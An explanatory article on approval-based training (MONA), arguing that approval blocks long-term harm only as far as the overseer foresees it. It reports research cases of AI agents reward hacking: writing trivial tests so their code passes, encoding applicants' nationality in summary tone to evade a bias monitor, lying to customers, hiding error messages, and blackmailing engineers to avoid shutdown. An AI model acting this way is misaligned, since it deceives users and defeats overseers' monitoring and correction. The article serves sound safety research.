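# Overseer Foresight as the Ceiling on the Safety of Approval-Based Training

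## Training an agent on approval, one step at a time

In approval-based training, an overseer rates each of an AI agent's actions by the consequences it will probably have. That rating alone determines whether the agent becomes more likely to act the same way again, regardless of what happens afterwards. AI safety researchers developed the method as an alternative to rewarding agents for results, because an agent rewarded for results can learn to produce results that only look good. The overseer has to judge what an action will lead to without checking what it did lead to, so much of the method's safety depends on how far ahead the overseer can predict consequences.

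Suppose a company hands its purchasing to an AI system, the *agent*. The agent reads a request from the factory for 4,000 bolts, asks suppliers for quotes, picks one, sends the order, checks the delivery and pays the invoice. Each of these is an *action*. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that gave the method its present form, defines a *step* as ending whenever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. A long email to a supplier is therefore one step, and the supplier's reply begins the next. Everything from the request to the payment is an *episode*.

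Reinforcement learning (RL) trains such an agent by trial and error. The training process gives the agent's behavior a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. The *overseer* is whoever makes the judgment behind the reward. Here that is the head of purchasing, but it could be a committee or another AI system. *Approval* is the overseer's rating of an action based on its expected consequences, without seeing the actual ones.

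The *horizon* is the last moment whose rewards can affect how training reinforces an action, and it need not fall at the end of the episode. *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) uses "episode" for roughly the span up to this moment, beyond which training doesn't actively penalize a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Carlsmith adds that people also call a game of chess an episode, whether or not it fits that definition. Separate terms are useful because approval-based training can shrink the horizon to a single step while the purchase takes a dozen.

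### Two objectives

Ordinary RL reinforces an action according to all the rewards that follow it in the episode. In the notation of Farquhar and colleagues, lightly simplified, it looks for an agent whose choice at step *i* is

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\left(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\,r_{i+1}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}\,r_{T}\right]\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step *i* (the quotes in hand and the budget left), $a$ is an action the agent could take, and $\arg\max$ picks the action that maximizes the expression after it. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The term $r(s_i,a)$ is the immediate reward. The sum in square brackets covers later rewards, from $r_{i+1}$ at the next step to $r_{T}$ at the last, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the agent's later choices and the suppliers' responses might turn out. The discount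 $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces rewards more the further off they are.

Suppose choosing a cheap supplier earns no immediate reward but leads to a reward of 10 three steps later, when the invoice comes in under budget. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward adds 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, to the value of choosing that supplier. Training therefore reinforces the choice, whether or not anyone understands why it led to the reward.

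*Myopic optimization* deletes the sum, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. On its own this would produce a poor purchasing agent, since most of what matters in purchasing comes later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, puts the future back by another route:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\left(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\right)$$

The first term, $r^{I}$, is the immediate reward for the step itself, such as a small penalty for a badly formatted order. The second, $r^{A}$, is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The head of purchasing might rate the choice of the cheap supplier a 7 because she expects the savings, or a 2 because she remembers that its last delivery went badly. A single rating can cover both terms, as it did in the language-model experiments of Farquhar and colleagues.

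Approval can come from a formula written by a programmer, a model that has learned from human preferences, or a research team that spends weeks on one rating. The agent may argue for its action before it is rated. Farquhar and colleagues rule out only approval based on the action's observed consequences.

Optimizing one step at a time can still produce a far-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's one-step choices are optimal for the whole episode if the overseer's approval always equals the total reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect after the action. With that approval, the MONA objective becomes the Bellman equation, the standard condition that an optimal policy satisfies. If approval instead equals the reward that some expert would go on to collect, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. Both results concern reward as the environment measures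 it, and both assume that the overseer knows these values, whereas a real overseer can only estimate them.

Developers can also pick a horizon between the extremes, counting the rewards of the next few steps and leaving the rest to approval. A discount shrinks distant rewards gradually, whereas this method leaves out every reward past the horizon. When the horizon covers several steps, the excluded rewards still have an indirect effect, because they shape how the agent will behave at those steps, and that behavior affects the rewards that are counted.

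### Where the idea came from

Researchers trained agents on human approval before anyone proposed it as a safety measure. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier methods, TAMER (2008) and COACH (2015), in which a person scores an agent's actions by how desirable they are overall.

Paul Christiano made the safety case in 2014, calling such systems *approval-directed agents*. He imagined an AI agent, Arthur, and a human, Hugh, whom he already called the "overseer". Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't pursue a goal in the world. Hugh looks ahead and gives higher ratings to actions he expects to turn out better. Christiano accepted that the weaker of Hugh and Arthur would limit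 the quality of the decisions.

The 2020 paper, also from DeepMind, turned this into algorithms. Uesato and colleagues reasoned that because approval already accounts for long-term consequences, a developer can take standard RL software, replace reward with approval, and set the discount to 0. Their main worry was tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever delivers its feedback. To address this, they had the agent request a rating for one action while carrying out another, sampled separately, so that an action that corrupts the feedback does not raise its own score by doing so. Their theory makes the demanding assumption that the user knows the environment well enough for the most approved action to also be the best one in the long run.

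*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, the organization behind the AI research assistant Elicit, describes a spectrum of ways to build AI systems. One of its examples is an adviser on trades, product launches and hiring. At one end, developers train the adviser on business returns, which favors decisions that look good in hindsight. At the other, the adviser imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them. A mixed version uses predicted long-term results only to choose among decisions that the supervisor already finds about equally good. Ought preferred foresight partly for safety and partly because data on outcomes is expensive or impossible to collect for a thirty-year forecast or a new policy.

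The 2025 paper stated the idea as the objective above and tested it in three small environments. Researchers are still studying how to build the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval in one of those environments with approval that a model had learned from data.

### What the feedback rests on, and where the credit goes

People who discuss "process supervision" often conflate two decisions that a developer can make independently. The first is whether to score an action by someone's judgment of it or by the results that followed. The second is whether the reward for a later step also reinforces the steps before it.

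Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems, and trained a model to predict those marks. In one variant, the agent wrote 96 candidates for the next line, kept the one with the highest predicted rating, continued from there, and later learned to imitate the lines it had kept. Each line was its own episode, so this variant combined judged steps with one-step optimization about two years before MONA. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.8% of this agent's contained a faulty step, compared with 12.4% for a model trained by RL with rewards only for final answers. The comparison is not clean, because the agent judged on steps had also trained on human-written solutions.

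Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more human judgments, about 800,000 labels on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions. They used the labels to train a reward model that picks the best of many finished solutions. They did not use RL to train the model that writes the solutions, so they did not have to decide how to assign credit.

It arises whenever designers feed step ratings into ordinary RL. Training then credits the purchasing agent's choice of supplier with every later rating as well as its own, and so favors choices that make later ratings easy to win. Farquhar and colleagues isolated this effect by giving two sets of agents the same ratings and varying only whether credit passed back to earlier steps. Unlike the MONA agents, the agents that received credit from later steps learned multi-step *reward hacking*, which means they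 earned high reward through a sequence of actions that the designers would have rejected had they understood it.

Step-by-step feedback can also rest entirely on outcomes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which scores a step without human judgment. A model finishes the problem many times from that step, and the score is the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. Developers of agents have even more reason to use outcomes, because outside mathematics it is rarely clear whether a single action was correct, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. MONA excludes such scores, because an overseer who ran the whole episode in the real environment and used the total reward as the approval would be doing ordinary RL.

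RL from human feedback, the standard method for turning a language model into a chatbot, is closer to MONA than its name suggests. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. During training, the language model gave one response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. If the whole response counts as one step, this is myopic optimization of human judgment. The methods can differ when the agent acts many times in a row, because developers must then decide whether to pass credit between actions. Under MONA, they do not. MONA also requires the rater to make a forecast. The OpenAI team tried something similar when it had labelers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because the labelers had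 to speculate too much about how people would eventually use the text. It switched to narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content.

| Where the score comes from | Later rewards also reinforce the action | Only its own score reinforces the action |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Ordinary RL on final profit | One-step training on scores computed from how episodes turn out |
| Judgment of the action | Ordinary RL on step ratings | MONA; RL from human feedback on single responses |

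### Harm after the horizon

*Post-horizon harm* is harm that an action causes but that appears only after the horizon. Suppose the agent picks the cheap supplier at step 2 and the bolts arrive at step 6. If a quarter of them fail inspection and the production line stops for a day, the harm falls inside the episode. If they pass inspection, the agent pays and the episode ends. The harm is post-horizon if the bolts then corrode two years later, inside machines that customers have already bought.

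Ordinary RL can teach the agent to avoid the failed inspection even if nobody foresees it. If the failure carries a penalty at step 6, that penalty counts, slightly discounted, against the choice at step 2, and after enough bad deliveries the agent stops choosing that supplier. Ordinary RL doesn't correct for the corrosion, because it happens after the last reward of the episode. Under MONA both harms are post-horizon, because the horizon for the choice of supplier ends with step 2.

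Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about control incentives. Roughly, an agent has a control incentive over a quantity if controlling it could raise the agent's score on its objective. Under ordinary RL, the agent acting at step *i* has a control incentive over every situation and reward from that step to the end of the episode. Under MONA, it has one only over the immediate situation and the two rewards for the current step.

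MONA is meant to avoid rewarding the agent for setting up a trick at step 2 that pays off at step 6, but it also does not reward the agent for avoiding a bad delivery at step 6. The agent can still learn to respond well when the bad bolts arrive, since the overseer can approve of sending them back and disapprove of paying for them. But those ratings reinforce only what the agent does at step 6 and do not change the score its choice of supplier got at step 2.

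Either harm can therefore count against the choice only through approval. If the head of purchasing suspects that the bolts will fail inspection or corrode, she rates the order low, and training discourages it before any damage occurs. If she thinks of neither possibility, the order gets the same rating as an order for sound bolts.

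## Why approval blocks only the harm an overseer foresees

The corroding bolts illustrate the *foresight ceiling*, the general claim that approval blocks post-horizon harm only where the overseer can foresee it.

1. No reward from beyond the horizon affects how training reinforces an action.
2. An action's approval depends only on what the overseer believes and values when she rates it.
3. So a post-horizon harm can lower an action's rating only if the overseer gives that harm some probability.

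Suppose two factories have identical agents, the same quotes and the same head of purchasing, but in one of them the supplier's zinc coating is too thin and nobody can tell. By premise 2, the two orders get the same rating, and by premise 1, no later feedback distinguishes them. Both agents therefore receive the same training update for the choice of supplier, even though one of them bought bad bolts.

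The agent might still avoid the bad supplier for an unrelated reason, such as slow delivery. Under the theorem on control incentives, MONA also gives the agent no reason to seek out the corrosion. But *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that removing an incentive for a behavior is different from prohibiting it, and the behavior may still occur incidentally.

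### Signals that leak back

Premise 1 holds by construction in the MONA objective, because the formula has no term for later rewards. But developers often train several versions of an agent and keep the best one. If they judge "best" by results, rewards from beyond the horizon influence which version they choose.

Krueger and colleagues tested this in a simple prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the agent half a point more now but loses it a full point in the next round. With the discount factor set to 0, the agent should always defect, and under a standard training method it almost always learned to. The researchers then trained a population of agents, regularly overwriting the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many of these agents learned to cooperate, even though each agent's updates still ignored the future. Larger populations and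 more frequent copying made cooperation more likely.

A different algorithm, Q-learning, failed even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation coincided with good rewards and the algorithm overestimated its value. Setting the discount to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee premise 1.

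A developer who picks among purchasing agents by their profit at the end of the year has in effect extended the horizon to the end of the year. That might eliminate agents that order from unreliable suppliers, even if the head of purchasing never foresaw the trouble. It would also favor any agent that had found a way to inflate measured profit, which is what MONA is supposed to prevent. It would do nothing about corrosion that appears a year later. Premise 1 is best read as a condition that developers have to maintain, and the ceiling applies to any harm that appears after their longest feedback loop ends.

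Letting some information about outcomes leak into the overseer's approval may be worthwhile. Rohin Shah, senior author of the MONA paper, has suggested letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, which would catch many silly errors. The overseer would still have to predict any effects that appear later.

### What a rating depends on

Premise 2 can be written as a formula. Suppose the overseer rates an action $a$ by averaging over the futures $f$ that she thinks might follow:

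$$r^{A}(a)=\sum_{f} b(f\mid a)\,V(f)$$

Here $V(f)$ is how much she values a future and $b(f\mid a)$ is the probability she gives it. The true probability doesn't appear anywhere.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a closely related result for RL from human feedback when raters see only part of what happened. Even with unlimited comparisons, training favors the agent whose behavior looks best under the rater's beliefs. In one example, an agent fails to install software and redirects the error message to a place where the user won't see it. If the user takes silence as a good sign, hiding the error gets more reward than showing it. The ceiling would disappear for a rater with perfect foresight, who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about its environment, because that rater would give correct feedback without observing anything.

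*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that limits on time, attention or care can leave a rater with full information in much the same position as one without it. The rating therefore depends on what the overseer believes when giving it. If an engineer nearby knows about zinc but nobody asks, that knowledge doesn't affect the rating.

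The agent can also change what the overseer believes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers, given immediately after each conversation. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and could only find out which models had it by asking the chatbot. The researchers scored the purchases separately: 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product without the required feature. During training, satisfaction rose while the average purchase score fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

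This supports premise 2, because the ratings followed the customers' expectations. But the chatbot had helped form those expectations. An overseer who starts with decent foresight may lose some of it once the agent has learned what to tell her.

The overseer's beliefs can also come from trained models instead of a person. One of Heath's overseers consisted of two models trained on past episodes. One predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behavior, the other predicted how likely it was to lead to reward hacking, and the rating was the difference between the two. This overseer used the results of earlier episodes to form an expectation about a new one, so it is likely to foresee harms that resemble something in its data.

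### How much foresight a large harm requires

Still, the overseer doesn't have to forecast accurately. Suppose the agent can take action X, which gains 10 but has a 5% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, or action Y, which safely gains 6. X is worth 10 − 50 = −40 on average, much less than Y. The overseer doesn't know that the chance is 5%. If she gives the harm a probability $p$, she values X at $10 - 1000p$ and prefers Y when that is below 6, which happens when $p$ is above 0.4%.

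| Probability the overseer gives the harm | Her rating of X | Her rating of Y | Action that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | −40 | 6 | Y |
| 0.5% | 5 | 6 | Y |
| 0.4% | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 0.1% | 9 | 6 | X |

The overseer in the second row underestimates the risk by a factor of ten and still blocks X, so a vague worry is enough. The overseer in the last row has also thought of the harm but approves X because she considers it so remote, which shows that thinking of a harm is not sufficient to block it.

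In general, if X appears to gain $g_X$ and Y appears to gain $g_Y$, the overseer blocks a harm of size $H$ when her probability exceeds

$$p^{*}=\frac{g_X-g_Y}{H}$$

The larger the harm, the less accurately the overseer needs to estimate its probability. If the harm were 100,000, an estimate of 0.004% would be enough to get the ranking right. If it were only 100, the estimate would have to reach 4%, so an overseer who put the true 5% risk at 3% would get the ranking wrong. With very large harms, the main danger is that the overseer doesn't think of the harm at all or dismisses it as practically impossible.

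To block X, the overseer must worry about it more than about Y. An overseer who feels that anything the agent does might have a 0.5% chance of disaster will rate X at 5 and Y at 1, and training will favor X. General anxiety about AI agents lowers every rating equally, so it blocks nothing unless doing nothing is an option and the overseer doesn't worry about it. The ceiling depends on the overseer's ability to tell the dangerous action from the available alternatives.

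Ranking the actions correctly is enough if the agent can predict the ratings, but otherwise the size of the ratings matters too. Christiano gave the example of Arthur, an AI agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that his overseer, Hugh, knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates crossing a doomed bridge −1,000, the expected rating of crossing drops to about −9 and Arthur takes the detour. Both sets of ratings rank the actions correctly, but only the second reflects how bad it would be to cross a doomed bridge.

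### Missed benefits and missed harms

According to Christiano, Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable, because Arthur takes an action only when it looks good to both. In chess, Arthur should play moves that are actually good. But if he sees a queen sacrifice that wins in fifteen moves and Hugh sees only a lost queen, Hugh will rate the sacrifice low and Arthur will play a duller move.

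Requiring an overseer's approval in advance limits performance. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, argued in 2020 that having to understand the advantages of each move beforehand would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades.

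The limit on safety comes from the opposite mistake, in which Hugh likes an action because he can't see what is wrong with it. "The minimum of the two abilities" is misleading here, because Arthur's ability alone offers no protection. Suppose Arthur knows that the bolts will corrode and Hugh doesn't. Arthur still orders them, because he chooses whatever he expects Hugh to rate highly. Making Arthur smarter therefore raises the ceiling on safety only if his knowledge reaches Hugh before the rating.

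The two mistakes also differ in severity. If action X were harmless and the overseer blocked it out of needless worry, she would lose 4. If she approves the real X, she loses 46 on average compared with Y, and far more when the harm occurs. Given this asymmetry, an overseer can choose to be suspicious, giving up some performance to avoid more of the harms.

Heath's experiments hint at how far the two limits can differ. With the best learned overseer, the agent showed no reward hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. Heath attributes the low score to too little optimization, which may also explain the absence of reward hacking.

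### Specific fears, suspicions and rules

An overseer can block the order for the corroding bolts without thinking of corrosion. She might be doing any of three things when she gives it a low rating.

The overseer may foresee the specific harm because the quote mentions a thin coating and she knows it won't last outdoors, where the machines will stand. She may only suspect some kind of harm because the price is 40% below everyone else's. In the worked example, that suspicion is enough for her to withhold approval if she thinks the chance of a very costly harm is above 0.4%. Or she may apply a rule that happens to exclude this supplier, such as buying only from certified suppliers, which her company adopted to simplify customs paperwork.

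An overseer's suspicion can block a harmful action only if it affects the rating she gives. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the model did well in formal evaluations and in trials with a small number of users, and the company went ahead. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's decision to trust those measurements over the testers the biggest miss. OpenAI was deciding whether to launch a model, not rating individual actions, but a head of purchasing can similarly approve an action she has a bad feeling about if the rating form asks for reasons and she can't give any.

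The rule about certified suppliers is an exception to the conclusion above, because it lowers the rating of the bad order even though the overseer has no belief about the harm. But this protection is accidental. The rule treats two certified suppliers alike even if one of them sells bolts that corrode, and if the company drops the rule when the customs paperwork changes, nobody will notice that a safeguard has gone. A more accurate statement of the ceiling is that approval blocks a post-horizon harm when the overseer foresees it, suspects it, or rejects the action on other grounds. The broadest such ground would be a policy of refusing whatever she doesn't understand.

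Sometimes the overseer needs no reason to reject an action, because she sees no benefit in it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money with a computer, which discovers that it can send phishing emails carrying ransomware. A monitor scans all outgoing code. Under ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, since this brings in more money. Under MONA, the overseer must approve of the compression itself, and if she has never worried about compression, she has no reason to rate it above leaving the code alone. The apparent gain in the formula for $p^{*}$ is then zero, so she will rank compression lower if she has the slightest doubt about it, or if she has no doubt but sees any small drawback.

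That reasoning depends on the step looking pointless to the overseer. If she thinks compression is good practice because it saves bandwidth, the apparent gain is positive again, and she has to foresee the misuse to block it. She most needs foresight when a harm comes with a benefit she can see, such as the low price of the bolts.

### Judging by habit and norm

In a 2020 exchange with Ngo, Shah argued that people mostly act on learned habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they meet something new. For example, most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and Shah doubted that they do so by comparing outcomes. He was replying to Ngo's claim that people would rate a capable agent's actions by predicting the outcomes and judging how good they were. Ngo had made that claim as part of a wider case that myopic training is equivalent to ordinary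 RL with a suitable reward. Shah's objection also applies to the picture of the overseer used so far, as a forecaster who weighs probabilities.

If he is right, an overseer's ratings can prevent harms she did not forecast. Shah pointed to a well-known case in which an AI agent playing a boat-racing game went around in circles to collect points. A human rating each action would not have approved of the circling, even if she had no theory of how the scoring could go wrong, because going around in circles is plainly not racing.

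Norms widen the range of harms that approval blocks, and they can pass on the experience of people who foresaw or suffered a harm long before the overseer began work. But approval still depends on what she can recognize. An order that satisfies every norm of good purchasing gets the same rating whether or not the bolts will corrode. Shah acknowledges that people turn to prediction when the situation is new, which is when an agent's actions are least likely to resemble anything the norms were made for.

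Shah agreed that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than herself would probably have to focus on consequences. But he expected the overseer, perhaps with AI help, to be more capable than the agent, and so able to judge actions in other ways too. How much habits and norms can add to foresight depends largely on whether he is right about the overseer's capability.

### Caution the overseer never taught

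An agent built on a language model has already been trained on text about corrosion, and earlier training may have made it careful. It might therefore turn down the cheap bolts even though no overseer ever penalized such an order.

There is evidence that caution learned in one setting can carry over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. One test placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas like those in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The training cut misbehavior on that test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting.

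OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes giving a model extra training on documents that portray either aligned or misaligned AI. The choice of documents affected the model's behavior in situations similar to those in the documents. It made little difference in ordinary chat, and on tests of the model as an agent, both versions performed like a model without the extra training. Work at Anthropic also shows that ratings alone don't determine how a model generalizes. Researchers first taught models one of two written statements of values, then trained all of them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model generalized from the examples in line with the statement it had learned, even to political opinions.

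So an agent may well avoid harms that its overseer missed. The ceiling applies only to what approval contributes, so an approval-trained agent can be safer than its overseer's foresight alone would make it. But approval can also weaken the caution an agent inherits. Suppose the agent starts out preferring Y, and the overseer, who sees no danger in X, rates X at 10 and Y at 6. Each time the agent tries X, training makes it more likely to choose X again. Inherited caution is safest where the overseer rates both actions equally or the agent never tries the harmful one, and most at risk where the harmful action looks attractive to the overseer. What the agent inherits may also be undesirable. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue reward hacks that its RL training never encouraged.

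### Learning between training runs

Overseers learn from experience. After the first machines come back with rusted bolts, the head of purchasing will rate thinly coated bolts low, and the next agent will learn to avoid them. This is consistent with the premises, because she now foresees the harm when she rates bolts for the next training run.

For some harms this works well. Once GPT-4o's flattery became obvious, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. The harm was visible within days, its source was clear, and OpenAI could bring back the old model.

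Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of repair patching and list the conditions it assumes. Someone must be able to tell that the behavior was bad. The designers must find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and they must be able to switch the agent off and replace it. All this must happen before serious damage occurs. In the bolt example, someone can tell after two years that the behavior was bad, but by then the bolts are inside customers' machines and it is too late to meet the last condition. If nobody connects a harm with the agent, the first condition isn't met, and the overseer learns nothing from the harm.

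When harm is rare, experience can even mislead an overseer. Action X causes harm 5% of the time, so there is a 60% chance that its first ten uses cause none. An overseer who watches X earn its 10 points ten times in a row will probably become more confident in it. If the chance of harm were 0.5%, X would still be worse than Y on average, but there would be a 61% chance that its first hundred uses caused no harm.

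Choosing agents based on experience is also a form of selection, like copying successful agents in the prisoner's dilemma experiment. Developers replace the agents whose harms they discover and keep the rest, with no way to tell which of those did undiscovered harm and which did none.

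## Harm that training seeks out and harm it stumbles into

An overseer can't train an agent to avoid a harm she doesn't foresee, but the main defense of approval-based training is that she doesn't train the agent to seek that harm either. An agent rewarded for results learns to repeat whatever produced the reward, including tricks nobody has thought of. An agent rewarded only with approval gains nothing from such a trick, so it would cause the same harm only by accident.

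In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues write that developers can, "in particular cases and ways", prevent bad behavior that they know will occur but won't be able to detect. In the paper, they compare the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Most work on oversight is meant to widen the beam by helping people tell good behavior from bad, whereas MONA is meant to keep the agent inside it.

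When no reward draws the agent toward a harmful trick, accidents can be rare. Suppose a trick for inflating measured savings needs three particular steps. An agent with no reason to take any of them takes each one 10% of the time, so it completes the trick in about one episode in a thousand. Under ordinary RL, each success reinforces all three steps, so the agent completes the trick more often and may end up using it every time. Under MONA, if the overseer rates each step no higher than the alternatives, training gives the agent no incentive to complete the trick more than once in a thousand episodes.

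The corroding bolts are a harder case because ordering them takes a single step and the overseer likes the price. Neither method rewards corrosion, but both reward the order, so the agent keeps placing it and causes the same accidental harm each time. The defense works for harms that are a means to some later reward, especially those that take several steps to set up, but it does little about harmful side effects of something the overseer wants.

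### The paths in the proof

The formal version of the defense is Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper, on control incentives. Farquhar and colleagues prove it with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. One node is the decision being studied, and others, the utility nodes, are the quantities that count toward the agent's score for that decision. Under a criterion Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2021, the agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that quantity, to a utility node.

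Under ordinary RL, every later reward is a utility node, and for any later step *j* there is a path

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\dots\to s_j\to r_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation that the action $a_i$ immediately affects, such as the order the agent has written. The path runs through every situation between the order and the reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. When it picks a supplier at step 2, it has a reason to arrange both what arrives at step 6 and how the delivery will be checked.

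Under MONA only two paths lead to a utility node:

$$a_i\to s_i\to r_i^{I}\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i\to s_i\to r_i^{A}$$

The choice of supplier still affects the delivery, so the arrows from $s_i$ to later situations remain in the diagram, but they no longer lead to anything that counts toward the agent's score for that choice. Even if the agent at step 2 knows how to fool the inspection at step 6, it gains nothing by preparing to do so.

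The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram already contains most of the argument. It applies to a real training process only if that process has no arrows beyond those in the diagram. A developer who picks among agents by their year-end profit adds a path from every action to that profit. An overseer who bases approval on simulated decisions also adds a path, and in one of the MONA experiments this was enough to bring back reward hacking. The theorem also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself.

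### Writing easy tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested the defense in three environments and built a trick into each. In the first two, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and each episode had two steps. The ordinary RL and MONA agents got the same ratings and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In the *test-driven development* environment, the agent reads a programming problem written in plain language and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then writes a program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for long code. A fixed copy of the model rates the tests only on whether they are valid and correct. Nothing checks whether they cover the problem, so ten copies of one trivial test can earn full marks.

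The researchers used 649 problems for training and held back 500 for evaluation, with ten to twenty reliable tests for each problem. The model could already program well, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They trained ten agents with each method.

The ordinary RL agents earned higher rewards during training than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, which did badly on the reliable tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing mostly sensible code, but the ordinary RL agent's tests had already become narrower. When the problem was to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a string, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, when asked for a program to sort a list, the ordinary RL agent wrote the same test ten times, using a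 list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it switched to programs that returned a constant.

This is good evidence for the defense, because the overseer could not detect the problem. It gave easy and thorough tests the same rating. Agents trained with ordinary RL and agents trained with MONA both tried the trick, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

But when two actions get the same rating, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer the good one. The MONA agents presumably wrote varied tests because the model already tended to. Easy tests may be slightly safer for the agent, since the agent is less likely to get the expected output wrong. Much longer training on these ratings might therefore have made the MONA agents' tests less varied too.

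### Passing on a nationality through tone

The *loan application* environment tests whether an agent will hide information from a monitor. The agent summarizes an application, then uses only that summary to decide whether to accept it. A second model reads the summary and penalizes any direct or indirect mention of the applicant's nationality.

The researchers generated the applications so that nationality would be tempting. They marked an application as one to accept if income exceeded expenses, flipped a random 30% of these labels, and then assigned nationalities to match the labels. As a result, cash flow predicts 70% of the correct decisions and nationality predicts all of them. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

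$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The researchers preferred an agent that scored 0.4 fairly to one that scored more by discriminating.

They trained five agents with each method. Those trained with ordinary RL scored well above 0.4, although their average penalties from the monitor were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. To find out how these agents scored so high, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary RL agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed at about 0.4.

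The ordinary RL agents had learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The agent described her finances favorably. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that her expenses left "very little disposable income" and rejected her.

A gloomy summary might sway any reader, in which case the trick would need only the first step. To check this, the researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it decide. Early in training, the untrained copy did nearly as well as the ordinary RL agent. Later the agent did better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned a code the copy couldn't read as well. By then the trick depended on coordination between the two steps, which MONA is meant to prevent.

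The monitor mattered less than expected. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary RL agent still hid it in the tone. The researchers think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision, so it rarely tried the open approach and found the hidden one first. A model's tendencies before training can therefore determine which harmful behavior it learns.

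### Blocking the camera

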